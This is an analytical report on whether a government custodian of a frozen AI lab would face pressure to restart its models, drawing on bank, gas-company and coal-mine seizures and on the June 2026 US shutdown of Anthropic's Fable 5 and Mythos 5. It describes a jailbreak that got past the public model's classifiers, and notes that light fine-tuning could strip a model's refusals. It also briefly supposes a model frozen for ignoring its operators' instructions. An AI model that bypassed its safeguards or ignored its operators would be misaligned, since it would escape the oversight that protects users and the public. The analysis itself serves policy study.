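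In 2021, borrowers with closed lenders paid a median rate of 3.0 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for those with active lenders. On an interest-only loan of £100,000, that difference costs £900 a year. The gap grew when interest rates rose. In a 2025 debate (Parallel Parliament's *Mortgage Prisoners Inquiry Bill [HL]*), Lord Sharkey said these borrowers were paying 8 to 9 percent, about four points more than other people could get. That would cost an extra £4,000 a year on the same loan.

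Campaigners and MPs pressed the government to act while UKAR still held many of the loans. In November 2018 the minister responsible, John Glen, promised to change the law if necessary to free borrowers with closed lenders (Hartley, 2018, *MP promises action for mortgage prisoners with 'inactive' lenders*). In June 2019, MPs from both sides of the House of Commons called for a halt to the sale of loans to inactive lenders (Thomas, 2019, *Treasury expects FCA to implement mortgage prisoner affordability reforms rapidly*).

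UKAR did not start offering new deals. It told campaigners that state-aid restrictions prevented it, according to Mortgage Solutions' *UKAR responds to mortgage prisoners over planned sale* (2019). Instead it tried to help customers leave by waiving early repayment charges and referring them to brokers. The regulator relaxed the affordability test for borrowers who were up to date with their payments, but few lenders wanted these customers, and by early 2022 the change seemed to have led to only about 200 switches.

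The closure went well for taxpayers. By April 2019 UKAR had repaid all £48.7 billion of the government's loans to the two companies. Its loan sales from 2014 to 2021 raised about £44 billion, according to UKGI's *UK Asset Resolution Limited (UKAR)*, and the last sale included Bradford & Bingley itself. The company entered liquidation on December 10, 2025, UKAR reports.

### Did the European commitment keep it shut?

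The state-aid agreement explains why UKAR offered no new deals. Ministers gave the same explanation in 2025, years after the last sale, when they had less reason to protect UKAR's business plan. UKAR could cite the agreement to turn down a sympathetic request without having to argue about whether these borrowers deserved help.

But the agreement does not explain everything the government did. Campaigners had also asked UKAR to sell the remaining loans to an active lender, which could have offered customers new deals without any new lending by Bradford & Bingley. UKAR's statement did not address this request, and when *Mortgage Solutions* asked why, UKAR said it had nothing to add. The Treasury minister Lord Livermore told the House of Lords that active lenders had shown very little interest and made no viable bids in any of the sales. But Scanlon and colleagues found that active lenders did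 buy a small proportion of the loans, which is hard to reconcile with his account. They attribute the outcome to UKAR putting the government's financial return ahead of the effect on customers.

In December 2009 the Treasury warned in a consultation paper that unregulated buyers might raise rates to levels borrowers could not afford, but the protective rules drafted afterward never took effect. In 2016 UKAR assured Lord McFall, who had written to it about the problem, that borrowers should get access to new deals once their loans returned to the private sector. Lord Sharkey said that UKAR did not put this assurance in its contract with the buyer, the investment firm Cerberus, and that it later told the BBC it had believed Cerberus intended to lend.

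The government was therefore keeping a promise to the Commission that also helped the government's own finances. A new deal at a lower rate would have reduced a loan's income and probably its sale price. It's unclear whether the Commission would have allowed a narrow exception for existing customers, which would hardly have threatened competition. The Treasury had persuaded the Commission to accept a much larger change at Northern Rock, but only with conditions and after most of a year of negotiation.

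### Gazprom Germania: a trustee takes over a gas company

Gazprom Germania, owned by Russia's state-controlled gas company Gazprom, traded gas and supplied German utilities and factories through its subsidiary Wingas. It also controlled Germany's largest gas storage site, at Rehden. On March 31, 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom announced that it was giving up Gazprom Germania, whose shares passed to little-known Russian firms. The new owner ordered the company's liquidation. German law required the economy ministry's approval for such a transfer, but nobody had obtained it.

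On April 4 the ministry appointed the Federal Network Agency, which regulates Germany's gas and electricity networks, as trustee until the end of September. The trustee took over the shareholders' votes and could instruct or dismiss managers. From the first day, its mandate included the government's aim of keeping the company supplying gas. The firm was still trading when the trustee stopped its closure, which had barely begun.

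Keeping the company open soon became much more expensive. In May Russia imposed sanctions on Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries, which cut off their Russian gas. The company still had to supply its customers at agreed prices, so it had to buy replacement gas on a market where prices had risen sharply. A company that had promised gas at €30 per megawatt-hour and had to buy it at €100, for example, would lose €70 on each megawatt-hour it delivered.

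In June the government arranged an emergency loan of around €10 billion through its development bank, KfW, and extended the custody under an energy security law that Parliament had just strengthened. The trustee renamed the firm Securing Energy for Europe, or SEFE. The government also had the Rehden site, which Gazprom had left almost empty, filled for the winter.

Germany nationalized SEFE, one of Europe's larger gas traders, in November 2022, turning a trusteeship that was due to last six months into state ownership. It canceled the old shares, put in new capital and became the sole owner. The European Commission approved the recapitalization in December, on terms that require Germany to sell most of its stake by the end of 2028. Germany used SEFE to replace Russian gas, and in late 2023 the company signed a long-term contract for large supplies from Norway's Equinor.

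The British government similarly took operational control of British Steel in 2025, after its Chinese owner, Jingye, said it was considering closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the UK that make steel from raw materials. The government nationalized the company on July 16, 2026, citing jobs and the supply of steel for construction and defense (Kirka, 2026, *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity*). It did so under a law that received royal assent that week (The News International, 2026, *UK government nationalizes British Steel, bringing company under public ownership*). The business secretary also promised a "decarbonized" steel sector, a goal beyond keeping the furnaces running.

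### The American coal mines: a restart that outlasted the custody

On April 1, 1946, about 400,000 American coal miners went on strike. The United Mine Workers, led by John L. Lewis, wanted the coal companies to pay for a health and welfare fund, and the companies refused. Coal heated homes and fueled railroads, steelworks and power stations, so the strike soon threatened much of the economy.

President Truman seized the mines on May 21 under a wartime law on labor disputes. In Executive Order 9728, he directed the interior secretary, Julius Krug, to take possession of the mines, operate them, and negotiate terms of employment with the miners' union. Krug left the companies' managers in place, so the mines lacked only miners willing to return to work.

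Eight days later he signed the Krug-Lewis agreement, which raised pay by 18.5 cents an hour and promised a federal safety code. It also created a welfare and retirement fund, financed by a charge of five cents on every ton of coal. The miners returned to work. The government had restarted production by granting what the owners had refused, and the money for the fund came from the coal business instead of the federal budget.

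The agreement covered only the period of government possession. In November 1946 Lewis declared the agreement over, and the miners walked out again. The government obtained a court order against the strike, which a private employer probably could not have done, because federal law sharply limited such orders in labor disputes. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court held that those limits did not apply when the government was the employer. It upheld the contempt finding against Lewis and the union, but reduced the union's fine from $3.5 million to $700,000 on condition that the union obeyed the order.

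Federal control did not make the mines safe. In March 1947, while the government was still formally in charge, an explosion at a mine in Centralia, Illinois, killed 111 men. Inspectors had repeatedly reported dangerous conditions there. The safety code existed on paper, but the custodian's most urgent aim was to keep the mines producing coal.

The mines went back to their owners at the end of June 1947, after 13 months, when the president's power to hold them expired. The union refused to give up the welfare fund it had gained under government operation, and in the contract signed that summer the owners agreed to pay ten cents a ton into it, twice the earlier rate. Later contracts continued and reorganized the fund, which paid for pensions and medical care and built hospitals in Appalachia. In 1992 Congress required coal companies, including some that had stopped mining, to finance health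 care for retired miners. Companies were still fighting over this obligation, which originated in the government's custody of the mines, in the Supreme Court in 1998, in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*.

### What separated the restarted firms from the closed one

Three differences stand out between Bradford & Bingley and the other firms.

| Firm | What it could still do | Who wanted it to operate | Whose consent was needed |
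|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock | Take deposits and make loans | The Treasury, the Bank of England, its managers | European Commission, which agreed with conditions |
| Bradford & Bingley | Collect payments on old loans | Borrowers and some members of Parliament | European Commission, which had approved a liquidation |
| Gazprom Germania | Trade, store and deliver gas | The German government | European Commission, for the later capital |
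| Coal mines | Everything except produce without miners | The U.S. government | The miners' union |

Bradford & Bingley could no longer work as a bank because the Treasury had sold its branches and deposits at the start. New lending on any scale would have required public money and a new way to reach customers. Northern Rock still had its deposits and branches when ministers changed their minds. Its two halves had the same owner and came under the same European approval, but only the half with the deposits and branches lent again. The state-aid terms followed the Treasury's earlier choice of which parts to keep operating.

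This explanation is weaker for borrowers' narrower request, which was to move their existing loans to a cheaper rate. A lender doesn't need branches or much new money to do that, because it has already made the loan. Bradford & Bingley had the records and staff to do it, and later a contractor. The state-aid agreement and the Treasury's interest in the sale price probably mattered more here than the missing branches.

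It also mattered that the mortgage prisoners were outside the government that owned their loans. Ministers could express sympathy, refer them to other lenders and continue with the sales. By contrast, the Treasury restarted Northern Rock because the Treasury itself wanted more lending, and the American and German governments were also pursuing their own aims. A commitment to keep a firm closed is much harder to keep when the official who controls the firm wants it open, which was never the case with Bradford & Bingley.

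The need for outside consent slowed and limited the Northern Rock restart but did not prevent it. At Bradford & Bingley, the same kind of rule held for as long as the state owned the firm, but the pressure against it was weaker and the government also had financial reasons to keep it. The two cases therefore can't show how strong such a commitment is by itself, which matters for anyone hoping to use outside commitments to keep an AI lab's models frozen.

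These four cases also cannot show how often custodians restart firms, because they were chosen for their relevance to the question. Restarts leave behind audits, lawsuits and new laws, while a custodian who closes a firm as instructed attracts little attention, so a selection like this probably makes restarts look more common than they are. The firms were also at different stages when the government stepped in. The coal mines had stopped, Northern Rock was shrinking but still lending, and Gazprom Germania was still trading under an order to liquidate. Only the mines restarted from a complete standstill, and their workers had stopped them, not a government that thought running them was dangerous.

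## What happened when two AI models were switched off under a US order in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it considered a risk to national security. Their developer, Anthropic, could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for all customers. Two weeks later the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to public use the next day.

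The June 2026 shutdown is the closest real case so far to the freeze and restart of a lab's models. Nobody seized Anthropic, so there was no custodian. But the government acted because it thought the activity itself was dangerous, whereas the coal mines and the British banks had stopped for other reasons.

### Two versions of one model

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, first shared a Mythos model in April 2026. The model was so good at finding software flaws that the company thought it too risky to release widely. Through Project Glasswing, selected organizations used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before hackers found them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the program began with 12 American technology and financial firms. By early June, about 200 organizations had access, according to Wingrove and Metz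 (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. When a classifier blocked a request, an older, weaker model answered instead. Anthropic said at the launch that it probably couldn't prevent all jailbreaks, which are ways around such safeguards.

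Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered export controls then but held off when Anthropic withdrew the company's access. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's classified networks, was reportedly pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

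### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic left them running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

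Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule also applied inside the United States. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that giving a foreign national access there is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a license for a French engineer in Chicago as well as for a user in Paris, and it needed one for its own foreign employees.

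By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone. In principle, it could have kept serving Americans, but the order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check the nationality of the hundreds of millions of people with access to Fable 5 as they logged in. Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

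The Commerce Department had never used its powers this way. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long advised companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export, as long as the user received no technology or source code. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

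### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. This description relies on Anthropic's account because the administration had published no technical account of its own when it acted.

Officials believed the bypass unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A White House official said they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick said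 he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would gain access to the models.

Anthropic answered that the bypass had produced only routine defensive work. It gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and also thought the government's response went far beyond what was in it, though Anthropic had shown her the report.

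Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrow question of whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. The company badly wanted its product back, but outsiders with a copy of Amazon's report could repeat Anthropic's comparison on public models. That comparison doesn't show what a skilled attacker might have obtained by developing the technique further.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted not only because of the bypass but also because they suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion in their talks about the bypass. If the suspicion was correct, a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have solved that problem.

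The two sides also disagree about how the company behaved. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details of the problem, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

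### The return in stages

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. On Friday Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a national-security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The first users got permission to return a week later.

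| Date | Step | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Release | Selected Glasswing partners | The public |
| June 12 | Export controls | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Exemption for a list of users | More than 100 US institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them | No customers |
| June 30 | Controls lifted | Approved US institutions | No customers until the next day |
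| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | Approved US institutions, with talks about other partners continuing | The public worldwide |

The institutions that could use Mythos again on June 26 included major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick named them in an annex to his letter and exempted them, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

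On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

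Anthropic's own announcement that day was more specific:

- It had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also stopped more harmless coding requests than before.
- When a future model clearly advanced abilities that matter to national security, designated government partners would get early access to test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release.
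- It would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It would set up teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for government tests.
- It would work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for companies that build the most advanced models.

Anthropic also said researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing center had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. During the talks, officials had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. They eventually accepted a fix for one bypass technique and promises of cooperation.

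The government kept some influence over the models after it lifted the controls. Lutnick announced that Anthropic no longer needed a license to export either model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But Anthropic said the same day that it was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved, because the administration had requested it, not ordered it. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

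### Who pressed for the models' return?

Anthropic pressed officials hardest. Its best product was offline, investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it had filed confidentially to go public. Its staff talked to officials almost every day, and co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. The company argued that the bypass was minor, and that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

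By June 16, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter organized by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wanted Lutnick to reverse the restrictions because, they said, defenders needed AI to find and fix flaws "faster than our adversaries" (Defense One, 2026). One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, The Next Web (2026) reported.

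Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In the letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published, they asked for his evidence, his criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide, but they did not ask him to restore access. They wanted answers by June 26. Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to its first users that day, but no public evidence connects his decision to their deadline.

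The administration said it wanted the public model back too. The weekend after the order, Sacks wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return to general release as soon as possible, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). When Mythos 5 returned, a Commerce Department spokesman said the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security".

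Parts of the NSA, including its red teams, lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). If the earlier reports are right, the agency had lobbied for the controls that cut them off. Red teams try to break into the government's own networks to find weaknesses, so the NSA had a practical reason to want the model back, but no public report shows that it asked. It may have asked privately, or used earlier versions instead if it still had access to them.

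Allies also had reason to complain, since the cut-off extended to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. But public reaction abroad was mostly about depending less on Washington. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians in several countries called access to the best AI models "critical infrastructure" that they needed to control better. The first stage of restoring access did little for allies, since it covered only American institutions and their staff.

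Most of the argument that the shutdown would help China came from commentators. Danny Jenkins, who heads the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that holding back the technology would "leave the U.S. behind". Five senators made a similar case in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), adding that a Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. The letter was dated August 3, a month after Fable 5 returned, so it cannot have influenced the decision. In June, officials are known to have acted on a different fear about China, that Chinese intelligence would get the models, which was a reason to restrict them.

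There is much less evidence of pressure to keep the models off. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, speculated that people worried about AI's dangers might welcome the order because it could slow development (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Ball himself called the order "cartoonish".

### Did national security pull the models back?

The sequence in which users regained access is the best evidence that policy goals shaped the government's decisions. Government agencies and companies that run critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back while the public still had neither model. They also got the version with fewer safeguards, so Lutnick was evidently judging the users more than the model. An official who wanted to keep American cyber defenses strong would have restored their access first.

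A cautious official who did not care about using Mythos 5 would also have restored access to selected institutions first. Lutnick worried that the models would reach foreign spies, and a hundred or so American institutions are far easier to vet than hundreds of millions of members of the public. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the sequence copied Anthropic's own approach, which had also begun with a select group. Both caution and a wish to use the model may have shaped the sequence, and the dates alone can't separate the two motives.

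The case is also a weak test of whether a freeze would hold, because officials never promised to keep the models off. They told Anthropic from early on that they would lift the restrictions once it met their concerns, so they kept their word when the models returned on June 30. The order was also narrower than a freeze, since it restricted foreigners' access but did not forbid Americans to run the models or Anthropic to train them further. Finally, the owner was still in charge and wanted to restart the models, whereas a custodian might have instructions to refuse.

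Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which removed a real danger if officials were right about the bypass. If Anthropic was right, there was little danger to remove, and the company won the model's return mainly by cooperating. Lutnick's explanation fits the cooperation account better. Asked in a September interview whether he trusted Amodei, he said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). A quick answer in an interview is weak evidence, though, and he had said in June that he lifted the controls after his department evaluated the risk.

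The case shows that a restart can be easy. Anthropic made Fable 5 available around the world the day after the controls ended, because it still had the weights, the chips and the staff. The legal side was nearly as simple, since one cabinet secretary imposed, narrowed and withdrew the controls within 18 days.

Choosing trusted users was a sensible precaution here because the government feared that people might misuse the models. If a government froze a model because it feared what the model would do on its own, such as ignoring its operators' instructions, a list of trusted users would reduce the danger much less.

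## Would the custodian of a frozen AI lab be pressed to restart its models?

The custodian would very probably be pressed to restart the models, because intelligence agencies, customers, lenders and shareholders could all gain from a restart. No government has yet taken custody of a leading AI lab and frozen its models, so any answer has to rely on comparisons with other seized firms and with how officials have treated privately owned AI labs. The strength of the pressure would depend on what kind of restart people wanted and why the government had frozen the models.

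### Four levels of restart

In the smallest restart, a few safety researchers question the model on an isolated computer. A larger one gives selected government agencies access, and a still larger one reopens the model to the public. Further training goes furthest, because it changes the weights and so produces a new model. All four require the weights but differ in the software, chips and staff they need. The quantities in the table are rough estimates.

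| Level | Software | Chips | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study by safety researchers | A program that runs the model, and tools for examining its internal calculations | One or two servers at first | A few researchers and an engineer |
| Restricted use by agencies | The same program, connected to the agency's own systems | Two servers to a few hundred | Perhaps a dozen engineers |
| Public service | Also accounts, billing and the classifiers that block dangerous requests | Tens of thousands of chips or more | Hundreds of people |
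| Further training | Training programs, data and tests for scoring the results | A few servers for a small change, tens of thousands of chips for a new generation | Researchers who know how the lab trains its models |

The first two levels can be small. Labs rarely publish the size of their best models, but suppose a frozen model has one trillion weights of one byte each. The file would be 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. One common type of AI server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in all. One server could hold the weights, but would have only 128 gigabytes left for the text that users are working on. Two servers would have 1,256 gigabytes left.

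Two servers would also be fast enough for a small team. The chips have to read through the weights to produce each word or piece of a word. Each chip can read about 4.8 terabytes a second, so 16 of them could read 1 terabyte in about 13 milliseconds. One user could therefore get at most about 77 words or pieces of words a second, and a single pass through the weights can serve many users at once.

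At full load, the two servers would draw about 20 kilowatts. Anthropic has signed an agreement with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That is up to 250,000 times as much. Unlike a public service, a restart of this size would go unnoticed outside the building. Even if the real model were ten times larger, its servers would fit in a single room.

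Further training needs more memory than running the model, because the computer also has to store the latest correction to each weight and a running record of earlier ones. A common method takes about 16 bytes per weight. For this model that is 16 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 15 servers before training begins. Methods that need less memory leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of extra ones. An agency with a few servers could use these methods to change how the model behaves, for example to stop it refusing certain requests. A custodian who allowed restricted use might therefore find it hard to prevent some further training.

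Restricted use may not need many people either. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, June 2026) describes a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA while it used Mythos. Others may have helped from Anthropic's offices, so the total was probably higher.

### What the Pentagon did when it wanted a model

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026 is the best evidence of how hard a security agency might press. Claude was then the only AI model on the military's classified systems, and the military had used it in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that fire without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts that permitted any lawful use.

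On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until that Friday to agree. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), he threatened that the Pentagon would otherwise either cut ties and label the company a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to force Anthropic to adapt Claude to the military's needs. A defense official said the talks were continuing because "we need them and we need them now."

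Amodei refused two days later. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to security. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth chose the security-risk label, and on March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the later court opinion.

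In September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly and thus causing important military operations to fail". The judges were worried about a company's restrictions, but a freeze would cause the same kind of shutdown wherever the military relied on the frozen models. But a San Francisco judge had struck down a parallel designation in August as unlawful retaliation, and in October a bipartisan group of 17 former officials urged the appeals court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

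The Pentagon was willing to give up its only classified model over two restrictions, so an agency that says it needs a model can sometimes manage without it. But the ban did not end the demand. The NSA, part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos three months later. Kelley and DiMolfetta reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) that other agencies were clamoring for new AI tools while the White House gave them no guidance. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Curi took this as a sign of a divided administration in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026). A custodian would probably get conflicting requests from different departments, which could make it easier to refuse any one of them.

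The Pentagon failed to get its terms because Anthropic's managers could refuse them. When a lab is in custody, the custodian holds that power instead. If the president can dismiss the custodian, as he now can FHFA's director, the government may need to replace only one person to get its terms.

### Could the government compel a restart?

If a custodian refused, officials might turn again to the Defense Production Act. The act gives the president several distinct powers, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The president can move government orders to the front of a company's queue, which is routine. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. The government has barely used the allocation power since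 the Korean War, so nobody knows how far courts would let the government take it.

Rozenshtein thinks much depends on whether the government is demanding an existing product or a new one. If it wanted the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions, the act's broad wording on allocation would slightly favor the government. An order to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would look more like a demand for a new product, which the act does not clearly authorize. Forced retraining might also violate Anthropic's right to free speech, although that question is unsettled.

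This distinction would make it easier to compel a frozen lab to allow restricted use of its models than to train them further, since the weights already exist. The custodian could also cite the act's regulations, which normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, since a frozen lab supplies nothing. But the Commerce Department can override that rule.

Officials may never need to test any of this in court. As Rozenshtein points out, a threat only has to be credible enough to change behavior, and a custodian who agreed with the government would not need to be compelled. The act was due to expire in December 2026, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). President Trump had cited it as one of the laws that already let the government control threats from AI, so officials see it as a way to stop a model as well as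 to obtain one.

### The argument about China

Officials who wanted a restart would very likely say that China was catching up. A former technical employee of a leading lab, writing as jhallard in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, put the American labs' lead at about seven months in early 2026. If only the frozen lab held that lead, a freeze of more than seven months could erase it.

This argument is much weaker if other American labs are still running. If the government freezes one of several similar labs, the country loses some capacity but keeps its lead. The argument is strongest if the frozen lab was well ahead of everyone else, or if the government froze all the leading labs at once.

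Events abroad could also change an official's mind about a freeze that had seemed reasonable. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists four developments that could lead Washington to tighten its control of AI labs. Two of them, a Chinese breakthrough and military dependence on the models, would also create pressure for a restart. The threat may develop quickly in cybersecurity. The Five Eyes alliance warned in June 2026 that leading AI models could sharply change cyberattacks and defenses within months, Defense One reported.

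But a restart could make the rivalry worse. The Cairo Review argues that when the United States treats its labs as strategic assets, China concludes that they are part of a national-security project and draws its own labs closer to the state. Each government then sees the other's precautions as a threat. A restart could also make the weights easier to steal, because each additional computer that holds them gives spies another chance. Officials suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June partly because they feared that Chinese intelligence would gain access.

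### The money a freeze would stop

Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion from July to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is about $184 million a day, so freezing all its models for 30 days would cost it roughly $5.5 billion in sales.

The company has little profit to absorb such a loss. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. Revenue growth also slowed, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

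Several groups would want that revenue back:

- **Customers.** Businesses provide about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Futurum Group, and by early April 2026 more than 1,000 of them were each spending over $1 million a year. A company that has built its own products on a model cannot replace it overnight.
- **Suppliers.** Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes reports that another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments is not included in that total.
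- **Lenders.** Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported but unconfirmed plan to sell about $35 billion of notes tied to Anthropic's computing capacity. Investors in such notes would be relying on a tenant that had stopped earning.
- **Shareholders.** The $965 billion valuation of June 2026 was about 22 times the company's annual revenue, by the estimate in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. That price assumes years of rapid growth. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so more people would feel the loss.

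Idle data centers would add to the cost of a freeze. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to InterCapital. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so a custodian who gave notice on the first day of a freeze would still owe about $3.75 billion.

However, the cost of idle chips is a better argument for renting them out than for restarting the models. Chips that ran a frozen model can run a different one, and Anthropic's spending on short-term capacity suggests there are buyers. Renting them out would be harder if a freeze released a huge amount of capacity at once, or if the government had frozen the other labs too.

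If the custodian could not pay these bills, the government might have to. jhallard calls this the "bailout trap". A failing lab would hurt the cloud companies that supply it and have invested in it, so the government guarantees its debts and then demands more control in return. The treasury would then have its own reason to want revenue, as the US Treasury did when it took the profits of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. While the government paid the lab's bills, its own budget officials would press it to restart the models, which are the lab's most valuable product.

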